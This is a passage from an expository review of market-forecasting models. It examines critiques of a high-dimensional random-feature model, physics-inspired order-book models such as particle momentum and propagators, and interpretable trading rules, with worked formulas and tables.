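At a penalty of $z=1{,}000$, which gave the highest Sharpe ratio in the original study, the returns of the 12,000-feature strategy had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the historical-average strategy over 1931–2020. The 12,000-feature strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.45 and the historical-average strategy had one of 0.43, both below the 0.51 from holding the market. The model's alpha had a t-statistic of 2.91 before Guo and colleagues controlled for the historical-average strategy and 1.16 after. From 1975 onwards, the alpha was insignificant even without that control.

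The number of coefficients is therefore a poor guide to this model's complexity. Guo and colleagues use effective degrees of freedom, which measure how strongly the fitted values respond to the data. An ordinary regression with an intercept and 15 predictors has 16. When they chose the penalty from the data each month, the 12,000-feature model had a median of about 2.5, including one for the intercept.

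They also show that forecasts can improve as features are added even when the features have no relation to returns. If such features are idealised and independent, the extra error of a ridgeless model is $\sigma^2/(\gamma-1)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in returns and $\gamma$ is the number of features per observation. With two features per observation, this error equals the noise variance. With 11 it is a tenth as large, and with 1,000 about a thousandth. The larger model is more accurate only because its forecasts are closer to the plain average.

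### An intercept the original model did not have

The correlation of 0.97 describes a modified model. Malamud and colleagues used no intercept and did not subtract each feature's average. Kelly and Malamud defend this by arguing that the average monthly return, 0.007, is close to zero. Guo and colleagues respond that the regression uses returns divided by their recent volatility, and that these scaled returns average 0.16, five standard errors from zero.

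Adding an intercept builds the historical average into the forecast, so a high correlation with it under a heavy penalty is partly guaranteed. In the original setup the correlation at the same penalty was only 0.50. These are the t-statistics of alpha before and after controlling for a simple rule, with the first row from Nagel's calculations and the others from Guo and colleagues':

| Version of the model | Rule | Before | After |
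|---|---|---|---|
| No intercept, ridgeless | Volatility-timed momentum | 2.42 | 0.95 |
| No intercept, ridgeless | 12-month average | 2.96 | 1.88 |
| No intercept, $z=1{,}000$ | 12-month average | 3.02 | 1.81 |
| With intercept, $z=1{,}000$ | 12-month average | 2.91 | 1.16 |

The plain average describes the modified model well but the original less well, and Nagel's rule seems to describe the original better. The comparison is inexact because the two studies treat returns differently, but it again suggests that the volatility of the predictors matters.

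Guo and colleagues attribute the original model's success to its uncentred features. Many of these barely change over 12 months, so they act almost like constants, and the regression can use thousands of them in place of the missing intercept. When the researchers centred the features but still left out the intercept, the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.46 to 0.12 and the t-statistic from 3.02 to 1.15.

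The critics' case is weaker for longer training windows. With a ten-year window, the alpha of the original model's ridgeless version had a t-statistic of 2.89, or 2.63 after controlling for the average return over the same ten years. Centring the features reduced these only to 2.33 and 2.24. Guo and colleagues discount significant results at long windows because they come from trying many combinations of window and penalty, and an investor would not have known in advance which to choose. Nagel reports that volatility-timed momentum also underlies the results for five- and ten-year windows. However, the plain average return does not fully account for those results.

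### Predictors from the wrong year

A more direct way to test whether a model uses its predictors is to give it the wrong ones. For every forecast, Guo and colleagues kept the returns unchanged but replaced the real block of features with one of the same length from a randomly chosen period, so a forecast for 1990 might use interest rates and dividends from 1953. The false features fluctuate as realistically as the true ones but contain no information about the returns being forecast. The researchers repeated the test 100 times.

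The real model's Sharpe ratio was 0.43, and about 67 per cent of the displaced versions, which used predictors from the wrong years, did better. The differences were tiny, with 90 per cent of the displaced versions between 0.42 and 0.44. Their alphas were also as significant as the real model's until Guo and colleagues controlled for the historical average.

This test also used the version with an intercept, so every displaced model kept the historical average. The method chose the penalty by its error in a single held-back month, which is a very noisy measure. In nearly half of all months it chose the heaviest penalty available, which removes the features almost entirely, so real and displaced predictors were bound to give similar results in those months. The test shows that this version gains nothing from data on the true state of the economy, but not that the predictors are worthless,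 because a better way of choosing the penalty might have made more use of them.

### Other evidence on complexity

Several other studies find limits to what such models can learn about the market as a whole. Nagel reports that Fallahgoul shows 12 months are too few to learn complex relations, and that Cartea, Jin and Shi find that errors in the predictors reduce the benefit of complexity. Coqueret and Laguerre (2026), in *Overparametrized models with posterior drift*, examined the strategy over separate 15-year periods. Its average monthly return was 4 per cent over the full sample, but 0.5 per cent in 1975–1989 and 7 per cent in 2005–2019. The level of these figures is arbitrary, since it depends on how large a position each forecast triggers, but the spread between periods is not. When Coqueret and Laguerre increased the bandwidth, the number 2 in the feature formula, returns became steadier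 but shrank towards zero, because a larger bandwidth in the kernel makes every past month count as less similar, which reduces the forecasts.

As markets change, the better choice may shift between simple and complex models. Kelly and Malamud call for research on how machine learning can cope with structural breaks. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2026) address this in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* with a procedure that chooses the model and the length of its training window together. For 17 American industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, the procedure achieved an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 4.9 per cent, measured against a forecast of zero, which was 14 per cent better than the best fixed window. They also show that around recessions, simple models with short windows can beat complex ones with long windows.

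Other evidence favours complex models. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) derives the smallest penalty at which a random-feature model can beat a forecast of zero. Portfolios that used this result did substantially better than portfolios built on short-term reversal, but this comparison doesn't show whether the model would have beaten a momentum rule or a 12-month average. Kelly's slides report that performance in foreign stocks, bonds and commodities also rises with the number of features.

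The strongest case for complex models comes from comparing many stocks, where each month supplies thousands of returns instead of one. In *APT or “AIPT”?*, Didisheim, Ke and colleagues (2025) find that models with more factors than training observations describe new returns far better than the usual small models. Nagel thinks momentum could explain part of this advantage when the training window is 12 months, since the closest match for a stock is usually the same stock a month earlier. But the models do much better with 30 years of data than with one, which he accepts as a sign of real learning. The market-timing model, by contrast, did best with the shortest window.

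In *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity*, Afsharhajari and Li (2026) used a method that selected at most 180 of 432 million candidate factors in each training window. The resulting portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 3.59, compared with 3.53 for one that used all the candidates. The model was much smaller and performed just as well, but it was still not readable, because each selected factor comes from a sine or cosine of randomly weighted company characteristics.

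### Comparing any model with simple rules

The same approach works for other trading models, even those whose workings are secret, because it needs only their past positions or returns. The researcher lists simple rules the model might resemble, calculates what each would have earned, and regresses the model's returns on those of the market and the rules. If alpha stays large, the rules on the list do not explain the model's success.

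Whether a complex forecast appears to follow a simple rule depends on which rules are tested. According to Guo and colleagues, the original study had already tried one momentum rule, the past year's average return divided by its volatility, and found that it did not explain the strategy. Nagel's rule is similar but uses the volatility of the predictors instead of the volatility of returns, and it explains much more. When a model's formula is available, as it was here, working through the mathematics is a better way to find candidate rules than guessing.

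A high correlation between two strategies' returns means that they made and lost money at similar times, but it can exaggerate how similar their decisions were, because both returns contain the same market movements. Suppose two investors choose their positions independently, and each holds one unit of the market on average with a standard deviation of one unit. If the market's average return is near zero, their returns will have a correlation of about 0.5 even though their decisions are unrelated. The original model's correlation of 0.50 with the historical-average strategy is therefore weak evidence on its own that the two made similar decisions. Comparing positions avoids this problem. Nagel did this for his rule and found that its positions were close to the model's.

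A model may still add something to a simple rule when the two are very highly correlated. A correlation of 0.97 leaves 6 per cent of the variance unexplained, or about 24 per cent of the volatility. If a strategy has a volatility of 10 per cent a year, the unexplained part has a volatility of 2.4 per cent. If that part earned 1 per cent a year, its Sharpe ratio would be about 0.4, as high as that of the whole strategy. The regression is therefore needed as well as the correlation. Its result is also uncertain, because a t-statistic of 1.16 is compatible both with an alpha of zero and with one more than twice as large as the estimate.

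A correlation covers only the conditions that occurred. A model and a rule can agree for 90 years because no case arose in which they differ. If the researcher can rerun the model, it is worth constructing such cases, as Nagel did with his reversing market. In that market, the simple rule correctly predicted that the model would keep buying after gains and lose money.

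## Physics-based models of the order book

Neural networks need explaining after training because their designers don't build in an account of how orders move prices. Some researchers, many of them physicists, start with such an account. They treat the orders in the book as particles and the price as the result of their combined movements, much as the pressure of a gas results from the motion of its molecules. Li and colleagues present their particle model of bitcoin as an interpretable alternative to deep learning. It performed about as well as a neural network on a one-second timescale.

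### Orders as particles

*Financial Knudsen number* (2015) summarises an early model by Challet and Stinchcombe that treats limit orders as particles. A new order settles at a price, a cancelled order evaporates, and a buy order and a sell order annihilate each other when they trade.

Models like this can get some things right without any assumption about what traders want. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003), in *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, studied a market in which everybody places and cancels orders at random. Its average spread is

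$$\hat s = \frac{\mu}{\alpha}\, f\!\left(\frac{\sigma\delta}{\mu}\right), \qquad f(\epsilon) \approx 0.28 + 1.86\,\epsilon^{3/4}$$

where $\mu$ is the rate of orders that trade immediately, $\alpha$ the rate at which limit orders arrive at each price, $\delta$ the rate of cancellation and $\sigma$ the size of an order. If limit orders arrive twice as often and nothing else changes, the spread halves. A second formula implies that the variance of price changes falls to a quarter.

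Farmer and his co-authors derived both formulas before they looked at any data, then tested them on 11 London stocks over 21 months. The first accounted for 96 per cent of the differences in average spread between the stocks, and the second for 76 per cent of the differences in variance. These are impressive figures for a model without intelligent traders, although each is based on only 11 averages. The formulas also don't make forecasts. Farmer and colleagues compare them to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature at one moment but doesn't predict their later values.

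*An empirical behavioral model of liquidity and volatility* (2007) points out that models that assume random orders produce too few extreme price changes, and that successive changes in these models are correlated in a way that real ones are not. Researchers using these models must also choose an arbitrary range of prices over which to measure the flow of orders.

In *Financial Brownian particle in the layered order book fluid and Fluctuation-Dissipation relations* (2014), Yura, Takayasu and colleagues modelled the mid-price as a large particle, like a grain of pollen in water, and the orders as the fluid that pushes it around. In dollar–yen trading, orders within 0.018 yen of the best quotes formed an inner layer that behaved differently from the orders further away. Over 100 trades, or about 160 seconds, the net change in the inner layer had a correlation of about 0.7 with the price change.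 That is an $R^2$ of about 49 per cent, but both changes were measured over the same interval, so it is not a forecast. They attribute the correlation to traders who see the price rising, expect it to continue, and so add buy orders and move their sell orders higher. If so, the orders partly follow the price.

### Velocity, momentum and kinetic energy

Li and colleagues worked with a record of every order, cancellation and trade on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. They give each order a velocity, although a real order stays at one price until it trades or its owner cancels it. They imagine that a new buy order has travelled to its price from the edge of an "active area" around the best quotes. Its velocity is

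$$v = \frac{p - (b - \alpha)}{\Delta t}$$

where $p$ is the order's price, $b$ the best bid, $\Delta t$ the sampling interval and $\alpha$ the active depth, which is the distance from the best quote to the edge of the active area. The order's size $s$ serves as its mass, so its momentum and kinetic energy are

$$m = s\,v, \qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s\,v^2$$

A cancelled order travels back to the edge, so its velocity changes sign. Sell orders come from the opposite edge, above the best ask, so their velocity is negative when traders place them and positive when traders cancel them.

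Suppose the active depth is $50 and the interval 0.1 seconds, and a trader places a buy order for 2 bitcoin $10 below the best bid. The order has supposedly travelled $40 in a tenth of a second, so its velocity is 400 dollars a second. Its momentum is 2 × 400 = 800 and its kinetic energy is ½ × 2 × 400² = 160,000. Here are the figures for some other orders of 2 bitcoin:

| Event | Velocity | Momentum | Kinetic energy |
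|---|---|---|---|
| Buy order placed $10 below the best bid | 400 | 800 | 160,000 |
| The same order cancelled | −400 | −800 | 160,000 |
| Buy order placed at the best bid | 500 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Buy order placed $50 below the best bid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell order placed $10 above the best ask | −400 | −800 | 160,000 |

The model adds up these figures for all orders in the active area. Total momentum is meant to capture the direction in which traders are pushing the price, and total kinetic energy the amount of activity in either direction. If the trader places the first order and cancels it while the best bid stays the same, the momentum sums to zero but 320,000 units of energy remain.

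The model is easy to interpret because anyone with the data can calculate the momentum by hand and trace a sudden jump to the orders that produced it. It is also simpler than the physics suggests. Because $\Delta t$ is constant, dividing by it only rescales the result. Apart from this scaling, each order contributes its size multiplied by a weight that falls linearly from the best quote to zero at the active depth, counted as positive for buying and negative for selling. Momentum is therefore similar to the order flow imbalance of Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov, extended to orders deeper in the book.

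To choose the active depth, Li and co-authors calculated for each possible depth the correlation between the price movement in a second and the volume of orders that traders placed or cancelled within that depth. They used the depth with the highest correlation, which was $50 for bitcoin and $0.20 for LUNA, a cryptocurrency that collapsed in May 2022. In an earlier paper, three of them had used $100 and $0.50 and left the choice "to be determined by the observer" (Li, Polukarov and Ventre (2023), in *Detecting Financial Market Manipulation with Statistical Physics Tools*). The claim that the model needs no fitting is slightly overstated, because the active depth still has to be chosen.

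### The reported results

Li and colleagues regressed price changes on momentum, and for bitcoin also on order flow imbalance. They used one hour of bitcoin trading from November 2022 and one hour of LUNA trading from the middle of its collapse. These are the $R^2$ values:

| | 1 second | 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, order flow imbalance | 9.4% | 1.9% |
| Bitcoin, momentum | 16.8% | 81.6% |
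| LUNA, momentum | 3.6% | 27.4% |

Over an hour in August 2023, the momentum model and an LSTM network in the style of Sirignano and Cont, retrained on bitcoin, each had a directional accuracy of about 60 per cent at one second. At ten seconds, the momentum model scored 78.69 per cent and the network 62.57. For the LUNA hour, the momentum model scored 58.70 per cent at one second and 69.82 at ten. There was no network for comparison because suitable snapshots were missing.

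The researchers compared kinetic energy as a predictor of volatility with VPIN, an established measure of imbalance between buying and selling. They used a Granger causality test, which checks whether adding one series' past values improves a forecast of another series based on its own past. Kinetic energy helped to forecast five-minute volatility for bitcoin but failed badly for LUNA, where VPIN did better. It beat VPIN for both coins only on a 30-second measure of volatility that the researchers introduced. Their general conclusion that energy predicts short-term volatility better for both coins omits the five-minute failure.

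The volatility tests are at least forward-looking, but their only reported results are p-values, which don't measure how much the forecasts improve. The tests also omit a simple count of orders, and busy markets tend to be volatile regardless of order velocity.

### Is it a forecast?

An $R^2$ of 81.6 per cent would be astonishing for a forecast. Naviglio and Lillo's best score for the next trade was about 12 per cent. The regression behind the figure is

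$$\Delta P_k = a + \beta M_k + \epsilon_k$$

where $\Delta P_k$ is the price change in interval $k$ and $M_k$ the momentum. Both have the same index $k$. As printed, then, this is a same-interval fit, even though the paper calls it a prediction throughout.

The results look like a same-interval fit too, because the $R^2$ rises steeply with the length of the interval, whereas forecasts usually get worse as they reach further ahead. Yura and co-authors saw the same rise in their same-interval correlation when they lengthened the window. A close same-interval fit does not guarantee good forecasts, as with the American stocks discussed earlier, whose next-minute $R^2$ values were negative.

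The directional scores may have the same problem. The paper states that the network predicted changes one and ten seconds later, but it describes the momentum model only as running on data from the same hour. One way to investigate is to calculate what accuracy each $R^2$ would imply if price changes followed a bell curve:

| | $R^2$ | Implied accuracy | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 1 second | 16.8% | 63% | 60% |
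| Bitcoin, 10 seconds | 81.6% | 86% | 79% |
| LUNA, 1 second | 3.6% | 56% | 59% |
| LUNA, 10 seconds | 27.4% | 68% | 70% |

The match is close, given that the bitcoin figures come from different days. A genuine forecast with these $R^2$ values would produce the same accuracy, so the table can't establish the timing. But it suggests that the directional scores measure the same relation as the regressions. If so, the network was forecasting the next ten seconds, while the momentum model was describing ten seconds that had already passed. The 16-percentage-point gap would then not be evidence that the physics-based model forecasts better.

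The comparison with order flow imbalance also seems unfair at ten seconds. In a regression with one input, the variance of the input equals $R^2$ times the variance of the price changes, divided by the square of the slope. By this formula, the published slopes imply that the variance of momentum grew nearly 12 times as much as that of order flow imbalance between the one-second and ten-second regressions. This is roughly what would happen if the researchers had added up momentum over all ten seconds but used only one second of order flow imbalance. It would also explain why the $R^2$ for order flow imbalance falls to 1.9 per cent, when it ought to rise if order flow imbalance and price changes are measured over the same interval.

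The ten-second windows also overlap. An hour contains only 360 non-overlapping windows, but the published test statistics imply about 3,585 observations, so a new window must have started every second. The overlap doesn't necessarily inflate the $R^2$, but it makes the results look much more certain than they are.

Even if the timing was the same for both models, the network was a weak baseline. It received one snapshot of the book per second, with 20 prices on each side, while the momentum model used every order. It had only 12 hours of training data, compared with 17 months for Sirignano and Cont. It was also trained to minimise errors in the price itself but evaluated on the price's direction. Regressing each price change on the previous interval's momentum, over a few weeks of data, would be a much better test and take little work.

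### Orders that follow the price

The formula produces momentum even when traders only react to the price, so a same-interval fit does not show that momentum caused the price changes.

Suppose a trader has an order to buy 2 bitcoin at the best bid of $16,000. Other people's trades then push the best bid up to $16,010, and the trader moves the order up to match. Cancelling the old order, now $10 below the best bid, contributes −800 to the total momentum, and placing the new one contributes +1,000. The trader has added 200 units of upward momentum by following a price rise that had already happened. A seller who moves an order from the best ask to $10 above it also adds 200.

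This is probably common, since traders eventually cancelled about 98.5 per cent of the open orders in the data. *Kinetic Theory for Finance Brownian Motion from Microscopic Dynamics* (2018) models the behaviour directly. In its model, high-frequency traders follow trends, and the whole order book moves with the price as if it had inertia.

It also weakens the paper's account of the LUNA crash. During the sampled hour, orders that traded immediately had upward momentum and limit orders had downward momentum. Li and colleagues infer from this that limit orders largely triggered the crash. But sellers who lower their offers because the price is falling also create downward momentum, whatever started the fall.

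### What the physics explains

The paper describes the model as "fundamentally a measurement tool" that offers no insight into the economic mechanisms behind people's orders. Terms borrowed from physics can easily suggest that the model explains more than this. In physics, momentum helps explain events because it is conserved. When two balls collide, one gains exactly the momentum the other loses, so anyone who knows the speeds before the collision can work out a good deal about the speeds afterwards. The paper says that conservation of momentum and energy can be applied to the order book, but none of its results depend on it, and the link from momentum to price comes entirely from the regression. A new order brings in momentum from outside, and nobody has to place another order to balance it.

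Traders also act on expectations about the future. Sharma, Agrawal and colleagues (2011) note that such expectations have no counterpart in the natural sciences, though their review, *Econophysics*, is generally enthusiastic about physics in economics.

In a follow-up, *Thermodynamic Analysis of Financial Markets*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2023) did assume a conservation law. They gave waiting orders a potential energy, like that of a weight on a shelf, which required a "gravity constant" for bitcoin. To find it, they took one calm minute, assumed that the orders' kinetic energy equalled the change in net potential energy (the buy side's minus the sell side's), and solved for the constant, getting 0.2958. Energy balances in that minute because they chose the constant to make it balance, but it cannot balance in general. Kinetic energy is never negative, while net potential energy falls whenever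 the buy side thins out relative to the sell side. In such a minute, the same calculation would give a negative constant.

The follow-up combines the energies into a market "temperature" and tests it on two bitcoin samples of 46 and 65 minutes. The correlation between temperature and the volume of trades was 0.33 in one sample and −0.20 in the other, which the researchers acknowledge may mean the relation is unstable. They also report confirming the active depth of $50, but this was originally the depth at which a correlation with price movements peaked, and is now the depth at which a different correlation reaches zero.

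The follow-up appeared in the journal *Entropy*. The latest version of the original paper, by Li and colleagues, is dated June 2024 and still labeled "draft".

The measurements may be more useful for finding unusual orders than for forecasting. The earlier paper on manipulation examined momentum just outside the active area, where there is less activity to hide a suspicious order. In spoofing, a trader places large orders to mislead others and cancels them before they execute. This appears just outside the active area as a jump in momentum that soon reverses, and a regulator can look up the orders behind it. Real data are not labelled for spoofing, so the researchers checked the method by inserting artificial spoofing orders. Whether the real jumps they found were manipulation remains a matter of judgement.

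### Propagator models

Another family of models, also developed partly by physicists, has much stronger evidence behind it. Bouchaud, Gefen and colleagues (2004), in *Fluctuations and response in financial markets*, started from a puzzle in data on French stocks from 2001 and 2002. Successive price changes in France Télécom were almost uncorrelated, even from one trade to the next, although prices should trend because buying pushes them up and tends to follow earlier buying over very long runs of trades.

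Their solution is that the impact of each trade fades. The price before trade $n$ is the sum of what remains of all earlier impacts:

$$p_n = \sum_{m<n} G(n-m)\,\epsilon_m \ln V_m + \text{noise}$$

Here $\epsilon_m$ is +1 if a buyer started trade $m$ and −1 if a seller did, and $V_m$ is the trade's volume. The propagator $G$ gives the share of the impact left after a given number of trades. The models of Taranto and colleagues and of Patzelt and Bouchaud belong to the same family.

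The fading has to happen at the right speed. Suppose that the correlation between the directions of two trades falls with their distance $\ell$ as $\ell^{-\gamma}$, and the impact of a trade as $\ell^{-\beta}$. Price changes are then uncorrelated over long horizons if

$$\beta = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}$$

as *Random walks, liquidity molasses and critical response in financial markets* explains. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, for example, $\beta$ must be 0.25, which means that the impact halves whenever the number of trades since then grows sixteenfold. If impact fades more slowly than this, prices trend, and if it fades faster, they reverse. In the stocks studied, the estimates lay close to the line between the two.

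Unlike momentum in the order book, this explains how three measurable facts fit together: order flow persists, impact fades, and prices hardly trend. Bouchaud and colleagues attribute the persistence to traders who want to buy or sell immediately, and the opposing force to those who supply them by posting limit orders. They compare the result to balancing a long stick on a hand, where small deviations from balance can lead to large movements.

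*Nonparametric Estimation of Self- and Cross-Impact* (2025) later tested the idea more widely. It estimated the propagator from 197 American stocks without assuming its shape and found that it follows a power law. A cruder version with exponential decay had nearly the same $R^2$ at a one-minute horizon on new data (15.5 per cent) as on the data used to fit it (16.4 per cent). The best results came when impact grew roughly with the 0.3 power of trade size, so that a trade ten times as large had about twice the impact.

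Hafsi, Lillo and Szymanski (2026), in *Calibration of Passive Market Impact with a Queue-Sensitive Propagator Model*, derive the fading from an assumption about expectations, which is just what the particle analogies lack. In their model each trade makes further trades in the same direction more likely, and the price always reflects the trades that the market should expect. In the simplest case, the impact of a trade after time $t$ is proportional to

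$$\xi(t) = 1 + \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\,e^{-\theta t}$$

where $\eta$ is the average number of further trades that each trade directly triggers and $\theta$ sets how quickly this influence dies away. If $\eta$ is 0.8, the immediate impact is five times the permanent one. A purchase raises the price at once by enough to account for all the buying that is likely to follow. If that buying does not arrive, most of the rise disappears.

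They also let a trade's impact depend on the size $q$ of the queue it uses up, with the formula $\kappa(q) = \kappa_0 + \kappa_1 q$. The earlier snapshot had 400 shares at the best ask and 1,100 at the best bid. With the made-up values $\kappa_0 = 1$ and $\kappa_1 = -0.0005$, a purchase has an impact of 0.8 and a sale of the same size has an impact of only 0.45, because the buyers' queue is longer and can absorb more. Limit orders therefore matter in this model because they change the effect of later trades, and they need no velocity of their own.

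The data are from trading in E-mini futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500 index. Adding the queues to the propagator produced a statistically significant improvement in fit on data outside the estimation sample. This too is a same-interval fit, since the model's price at any moment depends on the trades up to that moment. But the momentum model's $R^2$ of 82 per cent was measured in-sample, on the same hour of data used to fit its slope.

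The model's derivation treats buying and selling as independent, although Hafsi and colleagues find a correlation of 0.76 between the two at the same moment. They show that the propagator form still holds without this assumption, and their price regression does not rely on it. The model also ignores price changes that limit orders cause directly, for instance when the last order at the best bid disappears. This simplification is reasonable for this contract, whose spread was one tick at 97 per cent of trades, but would be less reasonable for a stock with a wide spread.

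### Neural networks with built-in laws

A physics-informed neural network combines both approaches. During training, it pays a penalty for breaking an equation as well as for errors on the data:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error on the data} + \lambda \times (\text{violation of the equation})^2$$

The number $\lambda$ determines how strongly the equation constrains the network. The method works well in engineering, where people know the equations for heat or fluid flow.

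According to *ARTEMIS* (2026), researchers in finance have mostly used such networks to solve existing pricing equations, such as those for options, rather than to forecast. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) is a recent example about price impact. It does not fit its network to market data, and in its baseline comparisons the network had no computational advantage over ordinary random simulation. There is little to explain in these cases, because the equation is the model and the network only calculates its solution.

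*ARTEMIS* is designed to forecast. Its penalties come from the principle that markets offer no riskless profits, which is economically sound because traders who spot such a profit take it until it is gone. But many forecasts satisfy this principle, so the penalties rule out some absurd ones without explaining why the network predicts a rise on a given day.

Other recent models use laws from mechanics. *The Enhanced Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) applies Newton's laws to trading algorithms. *Kinematic Tokenization* (2026) describes a price as an object that accelerates under a random force, and acknowledges that its laws are "prescribed in the absence of fundamental physics". Engineers can test Newton's law on a physical object because they can measure the force separately from the acceleration. The force on a price can only be inferred from the price's movement, so a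 suitable force can be found for any path the price takes. A good fit to the price is therefore not evidence that the price obeys the law, although the resulting velocities and accelerations may be convenient inputs for a trading model and are easier to interpret than a network's internal numbers.

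## Models built to be readable

The momentum measure for bitcoin is easy to read because its designers wrote the formula themselves. A model that learns its formula from data can also be readable if its designers restrict the form the formula can take. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on readable models, and that these are usually as accurate as less readable ones, or nearly so.

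### Rudin's argument

Rudin objects to after-the-fact explanations partly on logical grounds. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would be a complete copy of it, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its users can't tell which. A fund manager could tell clients that the model bought a stock because it was cheap, when the model had responded to something else.

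Black boxes can also be right for the wrong reason. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Stock Returns* (Kim, Jeong and Jang, 2025) quotes a warning from Rudin and co-authors about this "Clever Hans" phenomenon, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues. Such a model works until the cue disappears, and people who can read the model have a chance of noticing that it relies on the cue before that happens.

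Few investors would choose readable models if they forecast much worse, and the usual view is that they often do. *Volume-Centred Range Bars* (Sokolovsky, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2021), for example, describes a frequent trade-off between how accurate a model is and how well people understand it. Rudin calls this a "false dichotomy" in a passage quoted in CFA Institute's opinion piece, which also recounts how Rudin's team submitted a readable model to a 2018 competition meant for explaining black boxes. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (Deep, Deep and Lamptey, 2025) mentions short rule lists from a program called CORELS that were about as accurate as complex systems, and readable credit-risk models that matched neural networks.

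Neither example involves forecasting prices, which is harder than predicting whether borrowers will repay. People who have missed many payments are likely to miss more, and a lender noticing this pattern doesn't make them stop. In markets, different models often perform almost equally well, which makes it more likely that an accurate, readable one exists but doesn't guarantee it.

### Short formulas and curves

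A sparse linear model is a weighted sum with few inputs. The usual way to fit one is to choose the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_t (r_t - x_t\cdot\beta)^2 + \gamma\sum_j |\beta_j|$$

where $x_t$ is the list of inputs and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The ridge penalty in the 12,000-feature model shrinks coefficients without removing them, but this one sets many of them to exactly zero. The reader gets a short list of inputs and the effect of each.

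A linear model needs a short list of inputs to be readable. Kim and colleagues' data contain 114 company characteristics and 123 economic series, including three measures of days without trading and three of industry concentration. A linear model with all 237 inputs would be simple to calculate but not readable, because the coefficients of inputs that move together mean little on their own. A sparse model has a milder form of the same problem. It may keep one of two nearly identical inputs and drop the other more or less by chance, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the dropped input is irrelevant.

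An additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve:

$$\hat r = \alpha + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

In an additive model, the reader can look up each input's contribution on its own graph. A curve can level off, as the effect of large trades does, but it can't change with the value of another input. The toy model used earlier to explain Shapley values forecasts 4 for buying pressure alone, 1 for buying pressure after a price move, and 0 without buying pressure, whether or not the price has moved. If all four cases are equally common, the best additive model gives 3.25, 1.75, 0.75 and −0.75, so it is off by 0.75 in each case. Adding a term for the pair fixes this and is easy to read, but 40 inputs form 780 pairs, and a model with a term for each would be hard to read.

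Readable inputs do not guarantee a readable model. Sokolovsky and colleagues used patterns in traded volume that a trader would recognise, but fed them into a large collection of decision trees and then needed SHAP to explain the result.

### Five trading rules

Rule lists have the form "if A, buy; otherwise, if B, sell; otherwise do nothing", so anyone can trace a decision to the condition that triggered it. In a CFA Institute article, a co-developer of a system that learns such rules for picking stocks reports that it does almost as well as far more complex black boxes, but gives no figures.

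Deep and colleagues do give figures for a trading system based on five hand-written rules. They tested it on 100 large American stocks from January 2015 to October 2024, using only daily prices and volumes. One rule, called "institutional accumulation", buys a stock when its volume is more than 1.5 times the 20-day average, its price has moved by less than 10 per cent in 20 days, and its volume imbalance is above 0.30. The imbalance is

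$$\frac{\text{volume on rising days} - \text{volume on falling days}}{\text{total volume}}$$

over the past five days. The system sells after a gain of 8 per cent, a loss of 4 per cent or 30 days. The other rules look for momentum, rebounds, breakouts near a stock's highest price, and buying in quiet markets. Every trade comes with a sentence giving its reason, such as that large investors seem to be building up a position before a price move.

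A simple learning program keeps track of how often each rule has made money, and mostly ignores rules that win less than about 48 per cent of the time. Deep and colleagues trained it on 252 trading days, tested it on the next 63, moved both windows forward by 63 days and repeated this until they had 34 test quarters. Orders went through at the next day's opening price, with a commission of one dollar and a further cost of 0.05 per cent per trade. After these costs, the results were as follows:

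| | Five rules | S&P 500 fund |
|---|---|---|
| Average quarterly return | 0.14% | 3.31% |
| Annualised return | 0.55% | 13.2% |
| Quarters with a gain | 14 of 34 | 25 of 34 |
| Largest fall from a peak | 2.76% | 23.8% |

The average return is not statistically significant (p = 0.34), and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.43 per cent a quarter. Deep and colleagues report this and estimate that they would need 540 quarters to detect an effect of this size reliably. That figure appears to come from the formula for comparing two groups. For a single strategy it should be about 270 quarters, which is still nearly 70 years.

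The strategy kept 80 per cent of its money in cash, which probably accounts for much of the market neutrality the paper claims and of the small losses it describes as exceptional protection. The strategy's returns had a correlation of 0.53 with the market's, so it was exposed to the market, but with very little money. After the paper's adjustment for that exposure, a return of 0.06 per cent a year remained.

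The paper's main empirical claim is that the rules work in volatile markets. The average return was −0.16 per cent a quarter in 2015–2019 and 0.60 per cent in 2020–2024. This difference is not significant either (p = 0.12), and the rules lost money in all four quarters of 2022, a turbulent year. The two averages are also inconsistent with the overall figure of 0.14 per cent, because 16 quarters at −0.16 per cent and 18 at 0.60 per cent average 0.24 per cent.

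Deep and colleagues compare their Sharpe ratio of 0.33 with ratios above 1 in well-known machine-learning studies, and attribute the gap to their stricter testing. However, Gu, Kelly and Xiu also tested out of sample, but on different stocks and years. Because Deep and colleagues didn't test a black-box model on their own data, their study can't measure how much performance is lost by making a model readable.

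The imbalance formula illustrates how a readable rule can be false, because nothing in it identifies institutions. If a stock rose or fell at random each day on equal volume, at least four of the five days would be rising days 19 per cent of the time, and the imbalance would then exceed 0.30. Academic research on stock returns has the same problem on a larger scale. Most published patterns fit in one sentence, such as "small companies earn more", but Deep and colleagues cite an attempt by Hou, Xue and Zhang to replicate 452 of them in which 65 per cent failed, or 82 per cent after allowing for the number of patterns tested. A false rule is easier to challenge when people can see what it calculates, but they still need data to challenge it.

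### Averages of similar past months

Nagel found that the 12,000-feature model's forecasts amount to a weighted average of past returns. Relevance-based prediction, a method from Megan Czasonis, Mark Kritzman and David Turkington, uses such an average explicitly. In a student project at MIT, de la Borbolla Monge and colleagues used the method to forecast the S&P 500's volatility over the next month.

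The method calculates the relevance of each past month from its similarity to the present and from how unusual both months are. With a single predictor $x$, the definition simplifies to

$$\text{relevance}_i = \frac{(x_i-\bar x)(x_t-\bar x)}{\sigma^2}$$

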